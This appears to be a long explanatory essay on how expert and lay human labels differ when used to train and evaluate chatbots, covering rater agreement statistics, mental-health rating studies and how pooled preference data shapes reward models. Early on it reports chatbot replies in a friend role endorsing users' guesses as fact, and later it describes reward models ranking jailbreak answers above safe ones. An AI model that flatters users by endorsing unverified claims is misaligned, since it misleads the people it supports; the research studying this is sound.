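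The researchers took about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But the share of replies that stated guesses about people's motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher when GPT-5.6 answered as a friend than when it answered as a therapist.

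Two raters with clinical training, recruited from a university counselling programme, then coded 60 of the replies for three types of endorsement. They agreed that endorsement was present in 30 instances, counting each type in a reply separately. The lay raters were 94 American adults who answered a simplified version of the same questions, with about three raters per reply. The lay majority identified 18 of the 30 instances, or 60 percent. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86 percent of the time.

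At those rates, if 30 of 100 replies endorsed the user's version of events, the lay majority would catch 18 of them and miss 12. It would also wrongly flag 14 percent of the other 70, or about 10 replies. It would therefore flag 28 replies in total, close to the true 30, even though 22 of its 100 labels would be wrong. A developer could use these labels to estimate how common endorsement is and be nearly right, but a model trained on them would learn from all 22 mistakes.

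Lay raters scored the helpfulness of the replies from 0 to 4, giving the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the plain version 2.73. These scores don't reveal that the friend endorses more. The raters weren't wrong, though, because a reply can help someone feel better and still treat a guess as a fact.

With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42 and 75 percent. The trained raters agreed only moderately with one another about endorsement (0.40), so the standard that the lay raters fell short of is also uncertain. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harms anyone, and they point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

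In medicine, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate three chatbots' answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers, while the lay people rated all three chatbots about equally well. Both sets of ratings can be right, because the physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay people rated whether the answers were easy to understand, trustworthy and practical. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness ratings.

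### Fiction

Expert and general readers disagreed most sharply about literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, with the original author's text for reference, the one closer to that author's style.

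The study reports odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human text. For writing quality the figure was 0.13 among the expert readers and 1.82 among the general readers. These numbers exaggerate the preferences if one reads them as ordinary odds. The researchers divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, each of these is the inverse of the other, so if *p* is the share of choices that went to AI,

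$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 means the experts chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time. They favoured the human writers by a little less than three to one, not eight to one.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the passages that the writers had to imitate.

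| AI text | Readers | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Expert | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Expert | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference and strengthened the general readers'. It also removed the marks of machine writing, and an AI-text detector flagged only 3 percent of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97 percent of the prompted ones. Experts liked a prompted passage less the more obviously it came from a machine, partly because such passages were full of clichés, but general readers hardly minded.

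*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up with the same experts and 131 lay judges. For each pair of texts, it counts the majority verdict of three experts or five lay judges. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of pairs before fine-tuning, and the AI text in 62.2 percent after. The 82.7 percent is higher than the 73 percent of individual choices behind the odds ratio because majority voting increases the share of the more common preference. The lay judges preferred the AI text for quality in 56 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9 percent after.

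The follow-up also examined the reasons people gave. Lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted more lines and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the sentence structure. But their criteria were not always firm. One writer, after learning that they had preferred AI passages, admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability."

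The experts judged work by people with the same training, although never their own, so they may have recognised a familiar workshop style. That cannot fully explain their preference, because they switched to preferring the AI text once the clichés were gone. A short passage is also weak evidence of whether a model can sustain a plot, and all three models date from 2024.

### Knowledge, standards and taste

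An expert may reject an answer that lay people like because she knows something they do not, applies a different standard, or has different tastes. The lay verdict is an error only when it results from missing knowledge.

The lay rater in the painkiller question lacks knowledge that the pharmacist has, and would presumably change his mind if the pharmacist told him about the dose. The dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues had this kind of knowledge, and one rejected an answer for not warning a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet.

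People who have the same facts can still disagree because they apply different standards. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) examined how physicians and patients with type 2 diabetes judged health information from AI. The patients compared it with having no information, while the physicians compared it with adequate medical care, so both can be right when a patient calls an answer useful and a physician calls it insufficient. One of Szymanski's psychologists preferred a short answer because too much detail might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The psychologist was applying a standard of professional practice, and a lay user could reasonably want more detail for himself.

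Taste plays a large part in judging fiction. In the follow-up, one lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The complaint is a matter of taste if it is about quality, but it would be an error if it were about how well the passage imitates Wallace. The figures for the prompted texts fit this distinction. On style, where readers had an original to compare against, the experts chose the AI passage 29 percent of the time and the general readers 51 percent, about what guessing would produce. The general readers probably missed differences that the experts could see. On quality, the general readers leaned toward the AI text, and the experiment gives no reason to call that preference a mistake.

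Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to measure such differences. Using five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers, they trained a small model for each reader to predict, from 17 features of the text, which of two stories that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, to how themes and emotions developed. But the lay people and the critics had rated different stories in different collections, often with different questions, so part of the contrast may come from the material.

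A developer can test for missing knowledge by giving lay raters the relevant fact and asking again. If raters switch after learning that one dose is dangerous, their original label was an error. The label reflects their taste if they still like a phrase after learning that critics consider it a cliché. None of the experiments on MultiPref, emotional support or fiction included this second round, so they don't show how much of each gap was due to missing knowledge.

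### When more lay labels help

Because lay labels are cheap, a developer might hope to match one expert by asking many lay people. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each of *n* raters is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with eleven raters and about 98 percent with 101. If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 25 percent with eleven raters and about 2 percent with 101. When most lay people prefer the painkiller answer with the wrong dose, collecting more labels from them makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

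Adding raters helps only on items where a single rater is more likely to be right than wrong, so an average accuracy of 60 percent is not enough to show that it will. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and 95 percent of raters are right on each easy item but only 25 percent on each hard one. A single rater would then be right 60 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of eleven raters would be right on almost all the easy items but only about 3 percent of the hard ones, or 52 percent overall.

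The lay raters of emotional support could be in either situation. If all 30 instances of endorsement were equally hard to spot, panels of eleven would catch roughly two thirds of them, judging by the 60 percent that panels of about three caught. But if nearly everyone overlooks the same 12 instances, a larger panel will too. Raters who share a misconception also tend to make the same errors, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent, and a hundred of them may be little more accurate than a handful.

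The formula is not useful for questions of taste, because they have no correct verdict. More labels on these questions only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each answer.

### When the lay verdict should count

Most products are for people without expert training, and those people judge some questions better than experts do. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their college-educated general readers resemble the book-buying public more than the graduate-trained writers do. A publisher of popular fiction who followed only the writers' preferences could reject books many customers would enjoy. In a *New York Times* quiz the study cites, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text.

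Intended readers should also be the ones to judge clarity. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) tested simplified answers about diabetes on five people with a medical background and five without. The lay participants gave the answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for ease of understanding, and the medical participants gave them 3.50. The overall average was 4.76, which suggests that very few of the 49 ratings came from the medical group, so the size of the gap means little. Even so, a patient's report that an explanation was clear to her outweighs a physician's doubts, at least until someone tests what she understood.

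In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A developer who trained only on the physicians' scores might get excellent answers that patients cannot use, while training only on the lay scores could produce clear answers with dangerous gaps. Lay and medical participants gave the diabetes answers almost identical ratings for trustworthiness, 4.02 and 4.00, but a lay reader's trust is not evidence that the content is correct.

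Even where taste should decide, lay readers may not share a verdict. The general readers of fiction agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. Their agreement score for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts. They preferred AI prose 57 percent of the time, but that figure averages over people with different tastes, and a model trained to follow the average preference would go against 43 percent of their choices.

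## When experts disagree with one another

The trained writers who compared passages of fiction agreed with one another far more than general readers did, but their agreement score was still only 0.41. The two experts on each MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts half the time. Developers often treat an expert's label as the correct answer, but if an equally qualified colleague would have given a different label, the model's training depends partly on which expert the developer hired.

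### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 80 percent of items and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

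Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. Suppose two clinicians each review the same 1,000 chatbot answers and call 90 percent of them safe. By chance they would agree on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Each clinician has flagged 100 answers as unsafe, but only 25 answers are on both lists, which is a problem for a developer trying to find the unsafe ones.

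Researchers also calculate chance agreement in different ways. Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used for their physicians, assumes that raters labeling at random would choose each option equally often. For the two clinicians above, chance agreement would then be 50 percent, and kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.17.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for both categories and scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from random error.

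A raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without correcting for chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, and the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) put agreement among those who rated the model's answers at 71 to 77 percent. That could correspond to a modest kappa. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a small test in which two clinicians judged whether chatbots responded appropriately to a message whose second half was missing. They agreed on 74 percent of 50 items, and their kappa was 0.47. Most of their disagreement came from a difference in strictness. One clinician approved 26 answers and the other 35, which means that in 11 of their 13 disagreements only the second clinician approved the answer.

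### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts agree in mental health, where a wrong label can have serious consequences. They wrote prompts about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying the severity of the problem and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer. The rubric described every point on every scale, and the psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes together discussing it and practising on other answers.

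After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist and labelled their approaches safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. The table uses those labels for the three average scores. A 5 is always the best score, so on the two harm factors it means no harm.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culturally informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
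| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

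An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb, and no factor reached 0.30. The average of three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable than one psychiatrist's score, but its reliability still ranged only from 0.22 for boundaries to 0.56 for active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed widely on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points when the risk was support for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The study's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the subjects with the most disagreement, although the average difference was marginally larger for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602, against 0.598 for suicide). Seven of the ten answers with the widest spread of scores concerned suicide or self-harm.

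The safety-first psychiatrist gave a higher score than the culturally informed one in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower score in 15 percent. Their average scores differed most, by 1.69 points, on boundaries, which covers how clearly the chatbot states its limits and recommends professional help. On this factor, the culturally informed psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4.

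A steady difference in strictness between raters is enough to produce the negative alpha for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that some raters scored high where others scored low. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, because two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time, while the two raters' scores for the same answer never match. The negative alpha therefore doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders.

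In the interviews, the safety-first psychiatrist described looking for danger first and generally passed an answer that would not hurt anyone. The engagement-centred psychiatrist cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. The culturally informed psychiatrist stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's background, isolation and access to care, and so gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. For the safety-first psychiatrist, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

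Suppose an answer recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI. The safety-first psychiatrist gives it a 4 and the culturally informed one gives it a 2, so the average is 3. On the rubric, a 3 describes a chatbot that gives a partial disclaimer and is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way, and neither would recommend a partial disclaimer. One thinks the boundaries are fine, and the other thinks an essential statement is missing.

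### Where clinicians agree more

The subject alone can't explain the poor agreement, because other clinicians have agreed fairly well about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of risk. Six licensed clinicians rotated, with three rating each conversation on five dimensions of safety, and their alpha was 0.77.

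These clinicians completed a 30-item form instead of picking a number from 1 to 5. Many items covered things a reader can find in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a specific crisis line. Fixed rules then converted the answers into one of three ratings for each dimension: "best practice", "suboptimal" (not ideal but unlikely to hurt anyone) or "high potential for harm". A fourth label covered conversations in which the user had shown no sign of risk.

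The rules also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists. If a chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI, clinicians had to rate this as suboptimal, whatever they personally thought of it. The alpha of 0.77 is therefore good evidence that clinicians can apply the same rule, but little evidence about whether they would have chosen it. A language model that used the same form matched the clinicians' consensus with an alpha of 0.81, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the form.

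Other features of the study also helped. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and they trained on the task and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour varied a lot, and the clinicians used each of the three substantive ratings at least 24 percent of the time, whereas the psychiatrists' harm scores bunched near the top of the scale. An ICC is lower when the answers are much alike, even if the raters are just as careful. For example, if rater differences and errors contribute a variance of 0.75, increasing the variance in the answers' quality from 0.25 to 2.25 raises the ICC from 0.25 to 0.75.

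Clinicians still disagreed when they used the form. Each group of three had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and all three agreed on 336 of 450 ratings. The most common conflict was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", probably because a single serious item is enough to decide the rating. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if each rater were equally likely to dissent. Some of these splits may come from differences in training or skill.

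Experts also disagree when they have to fill in missing details of a case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments on whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion. At least one physician dissented in 22.5 percent of cases. For 8,526 of these cases, other physicians had recorded whether the user's prompt left something uncertain, and why.

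| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can presumably agree that a chatbot should admit when medicine has no settled answer, but they may disagree when the patient's age or history is missing, because each may picture a different patient. The engagement-centred psychiatrist described this problem in the interview, which arose because the psychiatrists saw only a single message and its answer. But missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement among the physicians.

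Physicians in that dataset also differed little in overall strictness, which accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgments. They differed more on particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas first attributed 15.8 percent of the variation to the criteria, but that share fell by about half once they allowed individual physicians to apply the same criterion differently. Differences in professional outlook would produce this kind of pattern, but misreadings of a criterion could too.

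Observable features and narrow questions improve agreement on some judgments more than on others. Physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues agreed closely about correctness when they judged one sentence at a time, but their agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was 0.24 for whole answers and between 0.27 and 0.43 by sentence. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician must notice what is missing and decide whether it should have been included.

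An outcome to check ratings against would help most in settling these disagreements. A pharmacist can look up a dose, but as the engagement-centred psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The users in both mental health studies were invented, so nobody could find out whether an answer had led someone to get help.

### A poor instrument or a divided profession

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible professional views and that better measurement would not make them agree. The interviews support this for boundaries, where two psychiatrists stated different requirements and scored accordingly. All three had also discussed the rubric beforehand, so confusion about the task probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

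But the rubric had faults that could produce similar numbers. A 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two separate problems. A 4 required both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care. An answer that makes the recommendation without the statement meets half of each description, so it has no proper place on the scale. If one psychiatrist gave a 4 and another a 2, the disagreement would be easiest to explain for this type of answer.

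The low agreement on correctness (an ICC of only 0.204) is harder to attribute to professional philosophy. The rubric defined correctness as agreement with clinical evidence, professional experience, common sense and verifiable facts, so psychiatrists could lower the score for quite different reasons. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists scored the same general impression of risk twice. The researchers also used a version of the ICC that counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. A version that ignores strictness would show whether the psychiatrists at least favoured the same answers.

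One argument for a coherent outlook relies on misread harm scores. The study describes the culturally informed psychiatrist as finding the answers the most harmful and the least adequate. But a 5 for harm on the rubric means no harm, so averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean this psychiatrist saw the least harm. The scores may well be coherent, since an answer can be harmless and still inadequate, but they don't fit the pattern the study describes.

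Further tests could separate the two explanations. The easiest would be to split the boundaries factor into questions about observable features of an answer. If the psychiatrists agree that an answer recommends a doctor and never mentions being an AI, but still disagree about whether that is acceptable, they differ on principle. If the disagreement disappears, the rubric caused it. Adding some plainly dangerous answers would show whether the low ICCs come from a lack of variety among the answers.

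Having experts rate the same items twice would show how much of their disagreement is random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of a borderline type of abnormality only 53 percent of the time. No psychiatrist or HealthBench physician judged the same item twice.

More raters are essential because each approach has only one representative among the three psychiatrists, who also differ in specialty and experience (four to 13 years). A larger study could ask psychiatrists to declare their approach before scoring. If approaches matter, psychiatrists who share one should agree with each other more than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for replication with other panels. The evidence suggests that both a bad scale and a real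 dispute contribute to the disagreement over boundaries, but it doesn't yet show which of the two explains the disagreement over suicide and self-harm.

### Repair, adjudicate or keep the views apart

Suppose two pharmacists give different maximum doses for the painkiller. One may have pictured a healthy adult and the other someone with liver disease. The question is flawed because it leaves out the patient's details, and a discussion between the pharmacists would only hide that. The developer should add the details and ask both again. A rating scale needs the same kind of correction when one of its points combines two faults. Measuring agreement on each factor in a small pilot would reveal many such problems before the expensive labelling begins.

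If two pharmacists have the same patient in mind but disagree because one relied on an outdated reference, they should adjudicate, which means comparing their reasons and settling on one label, or having another expert decide. This works when evidence can change someone's mind. The experts should label independently first, and the developer should keep those original labels, because the final one doesn't show how much the experts initially disagreed.

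Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication in mental health. They argue that long discussion may teach experts to conform, and that forcing agreement would require someone to give up a defensible clinical view. These are good objections to adjudicating whether a chatbot must announce that it is an AI, but they are much weaker when the dispute is over whether an answer included a crisis line, which anyone can settle by rereading the answer.

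For disputes of principle, they recommend storing each rating with the approach the rater declared in advance. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this without knowing who will use it, but can still treat wide disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. Someone must also decide which approach the product will follow. If the ratings are simply averaged, the product ends up with an approach that nobody has had to justify.

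In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data annotation and argue that common statistical methods treat differences of opinion as error. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat disagreement caused by a badly worded question as a clash of philosophies. The boundaries factor could be split into two questions: whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and whether it needed to. The psychiatrists should be able to agree on one label for the first, so only their answers to the second need to be recorded separately.

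## What is lost when all labels go into one dataset

Pairwise preference datasets usually have no field for who made each choice or which question they answered. Once a developer combines users' and specialists' labels in one dataset, training treats them alike.

Suppose 900 users choose which of two answers about a painkiller they like better, and 60 percent pick A, which is warm but recommends twice the safe dose. Pharmacists provide another 100 labels by choosing which answer gives the correct daily maximum, and 95 percent of those labels go to B, which is curt but correct. The gaps in the table are the score differences that best fit each set of choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

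| Labels | For A | For B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 users | 540 | 360 | 0.41 in favour of A |
| 100 pharmacists | 5 | 95 | 2.94 in favour of B |
| All 1,000 together | 545 | 455 | 0.18 in favour of A |

A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns to score the wrong dose above the right one, although the pharmacists were almost unanimous. The gap is only 0.18, but reinforcement learning can magnify small gaps, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.05, the optimal trained model's odds of writing A (the wrong dose) rather than B are about 37 times the starting model's.

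The result also depends on how many people from each group gave labels. If the developer counts every pharmacist's label twice, the vote is tied at 550 each, and any higher weight puts B ahead. Hiring 300 pharmacists instead of 100 would also have made B the winner. The users as a group have nine times the pharmacists' influence because users give labels for free and pharmacists charge by the hour, not because anyone decided on that ratio.

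Quality control can make the problem worse. Munir and colleagues report that crowdsourcing projects often judge annotators partly by how rarely they disagree with others. A pharmacist who picks B disagrees with most of this pool, so filtering annotators this way could remove the ones who know the correct dose.

### Why the original facts cannot be recovered

A second pair of answers is about how to store the tablets. Of the same 900 users, 490 prefer the first answer, as do 55 of the 100 pharmacists. The pooled count is again 545 to 455 and the fitted gap is again 0.18, even though both groups share a mild preference here, while the pharmacists had spotted a dangerous error in the first pair. Even a developer who remembers the size of each group can't recover how each group voted from the pooled count, because any number of pharmacists from 0 to 100 could have preferred the answer with 545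 votes.

More labels of the same kind would not help, because they encode only the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) calculated how much that probability leaves unknown when the labels are anonymous and annotators must choose one of the two answers. If 54.5 percent of labels favor A, anywhere from none to 91 percent of the annotators could have no preference and be choosing at random.

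Researchers could recover part of what is missing by adding a "no preference" button and asking some annotators the same question twice. The button would let them count the people who have no preference. The repeated questions would let them estimate how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, because such differences make two people disagree with each other more often than one person gives conflicting answers. Suppose 90 percent of annotators are users, who each choose A 60 percent of the time, and 10 percent are pharmacists, who each choose B 95 percent of the time. Two random annotators would disagree 49.6 percent of the time, and a random annotator asked twice would give conflicting answers 44.2 percent of the time. If everyone had a fixed view and the overall split between A and B were the same, two annotators would still disagree 49.6 percent of the time,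 but no annotator would give conflicting answers.

Neither change would show that the annotators who keep disagreeing are pharmacists, or that they are right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a related result, that a developer cannot identify hidden types of annotator from choices between two answers and would need rankings of at least three. Recording each annotator's profession is much simpler than inferring annotator types from rankings.

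Pooling can make quite different labels identical in several ways.

| What pooling erases | Labels that end up the same |
|---|---|
| Who judged | A user's vote for B and a pharmacist's vote for B |
| The question | B as the answer people like and B as the answer with the correct dose |
| The scale | Scores of 6 and 4 from a generous rater, and of 2 and 1 from a strict one |
| The strength | "Slightly better" and "much better" |
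| The disagreement | A majority of 545 to 455 and a unanimous vote |

When developers replace individual votes with one majority label, they lose the record of disagreement among labelers. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do this deliberately to remove noise.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the question the annotator was asked, or the day of the week, if it affects people's choices. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count.

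The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter places below it. The candidate with the most points wins. For chatbot answers, this amounts to ranking each answer by its average win rate against the others.

The proof rests on a property of the Bradley-Terry loss. Where the loss is smallest, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

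$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\left(r(a) - r(b)\right) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of all annotators who choose *a* over *b*. If the two sides differed, changing the score of *a* would reduce the loss. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with more actual wins must get the higher scores. The result assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise, so the result holds only approximately for them.

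The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose a third painkiller answer, C, gives the correct dose like B but also scolds the user for not reading the packet. Of 100 annotators, 60 judge by tone and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 judge by dose and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
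| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A is the first choice of 60 people and beats each rival head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a candidate among the known faults of the Borda count. B wins here because nobody ranks it last. No set of scores can match all three head-to-head results, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the closest fit, which predicts that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, although only 40 percent did.

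The correct answer wins here only because C happens to be the third answer. Without C, A would win 60 to 40. If the third answer were a duller copy of A that everyone ranked just below it, A's average win rate would be 80 percent and B's 40 percent. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many near-copies of one answer. The order of processing matters too. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority label, A wins, because answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win.

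Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 60 people who like A falsely ranked B last, B's average win rate would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

Supporters of the Borda count like that it favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics usually object that it rewards bland answers.

Pooling people's choices also ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from low-income families. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for each of 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for each of the other 20 percent. Including the information raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but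 80 percent of users would choose the answer without it. Ratings could reveal the average benefit if each person's score accurately reflected their own benefit. The researchers proved that no method can always even rank answers correctly by average benefit from choices alone, however many choices it has.

They also tested what happens when one dataset mixes two questions. In half of the HH-RLHF comparisons they used, crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4 percent of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent, and the model trained on both in 25.1 percent.

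On ordinary prompts, the helpfulness model picked the more helpful answer 72.6 percent of the time, the pooled model 68.2 percent, and the harmlessness model 49.5 percent, which is no better than chance. Pooling therefore produced a compromise between safety and helpfulness, but the balance came from the mix of data rather than from a decision about how much risk to accept.

### Predicting a range of scores

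Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and spread *s*, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a number into a probability much as the sigmoid does. Another version divides the scores into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step. A wide range is a sign that something outside the data affected how people judged the answer.

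On HH-RLHF, the method detected the mixed questions. With bell curves, the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the pooled data. The researchers then judged each answer cautiously, by a score near the bottom of its range. This reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer won from 30.5 to 20.3 percent for the bell-curve model and from 32.1 to 13.4 percent for the step model. Without this change, both models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary pooled model. With it, both still picked the more helpful answer about 66 percent of the time.

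In the painkiller example, a cautious method might well reject answer A, because the pharmacists' judgments would lower the bottom of its range. It could just as easily reject B if some users found its tone unbearable. The method detects disagreement about an answer, but it can't distinguish a warning about the dose from a complaint about tone.

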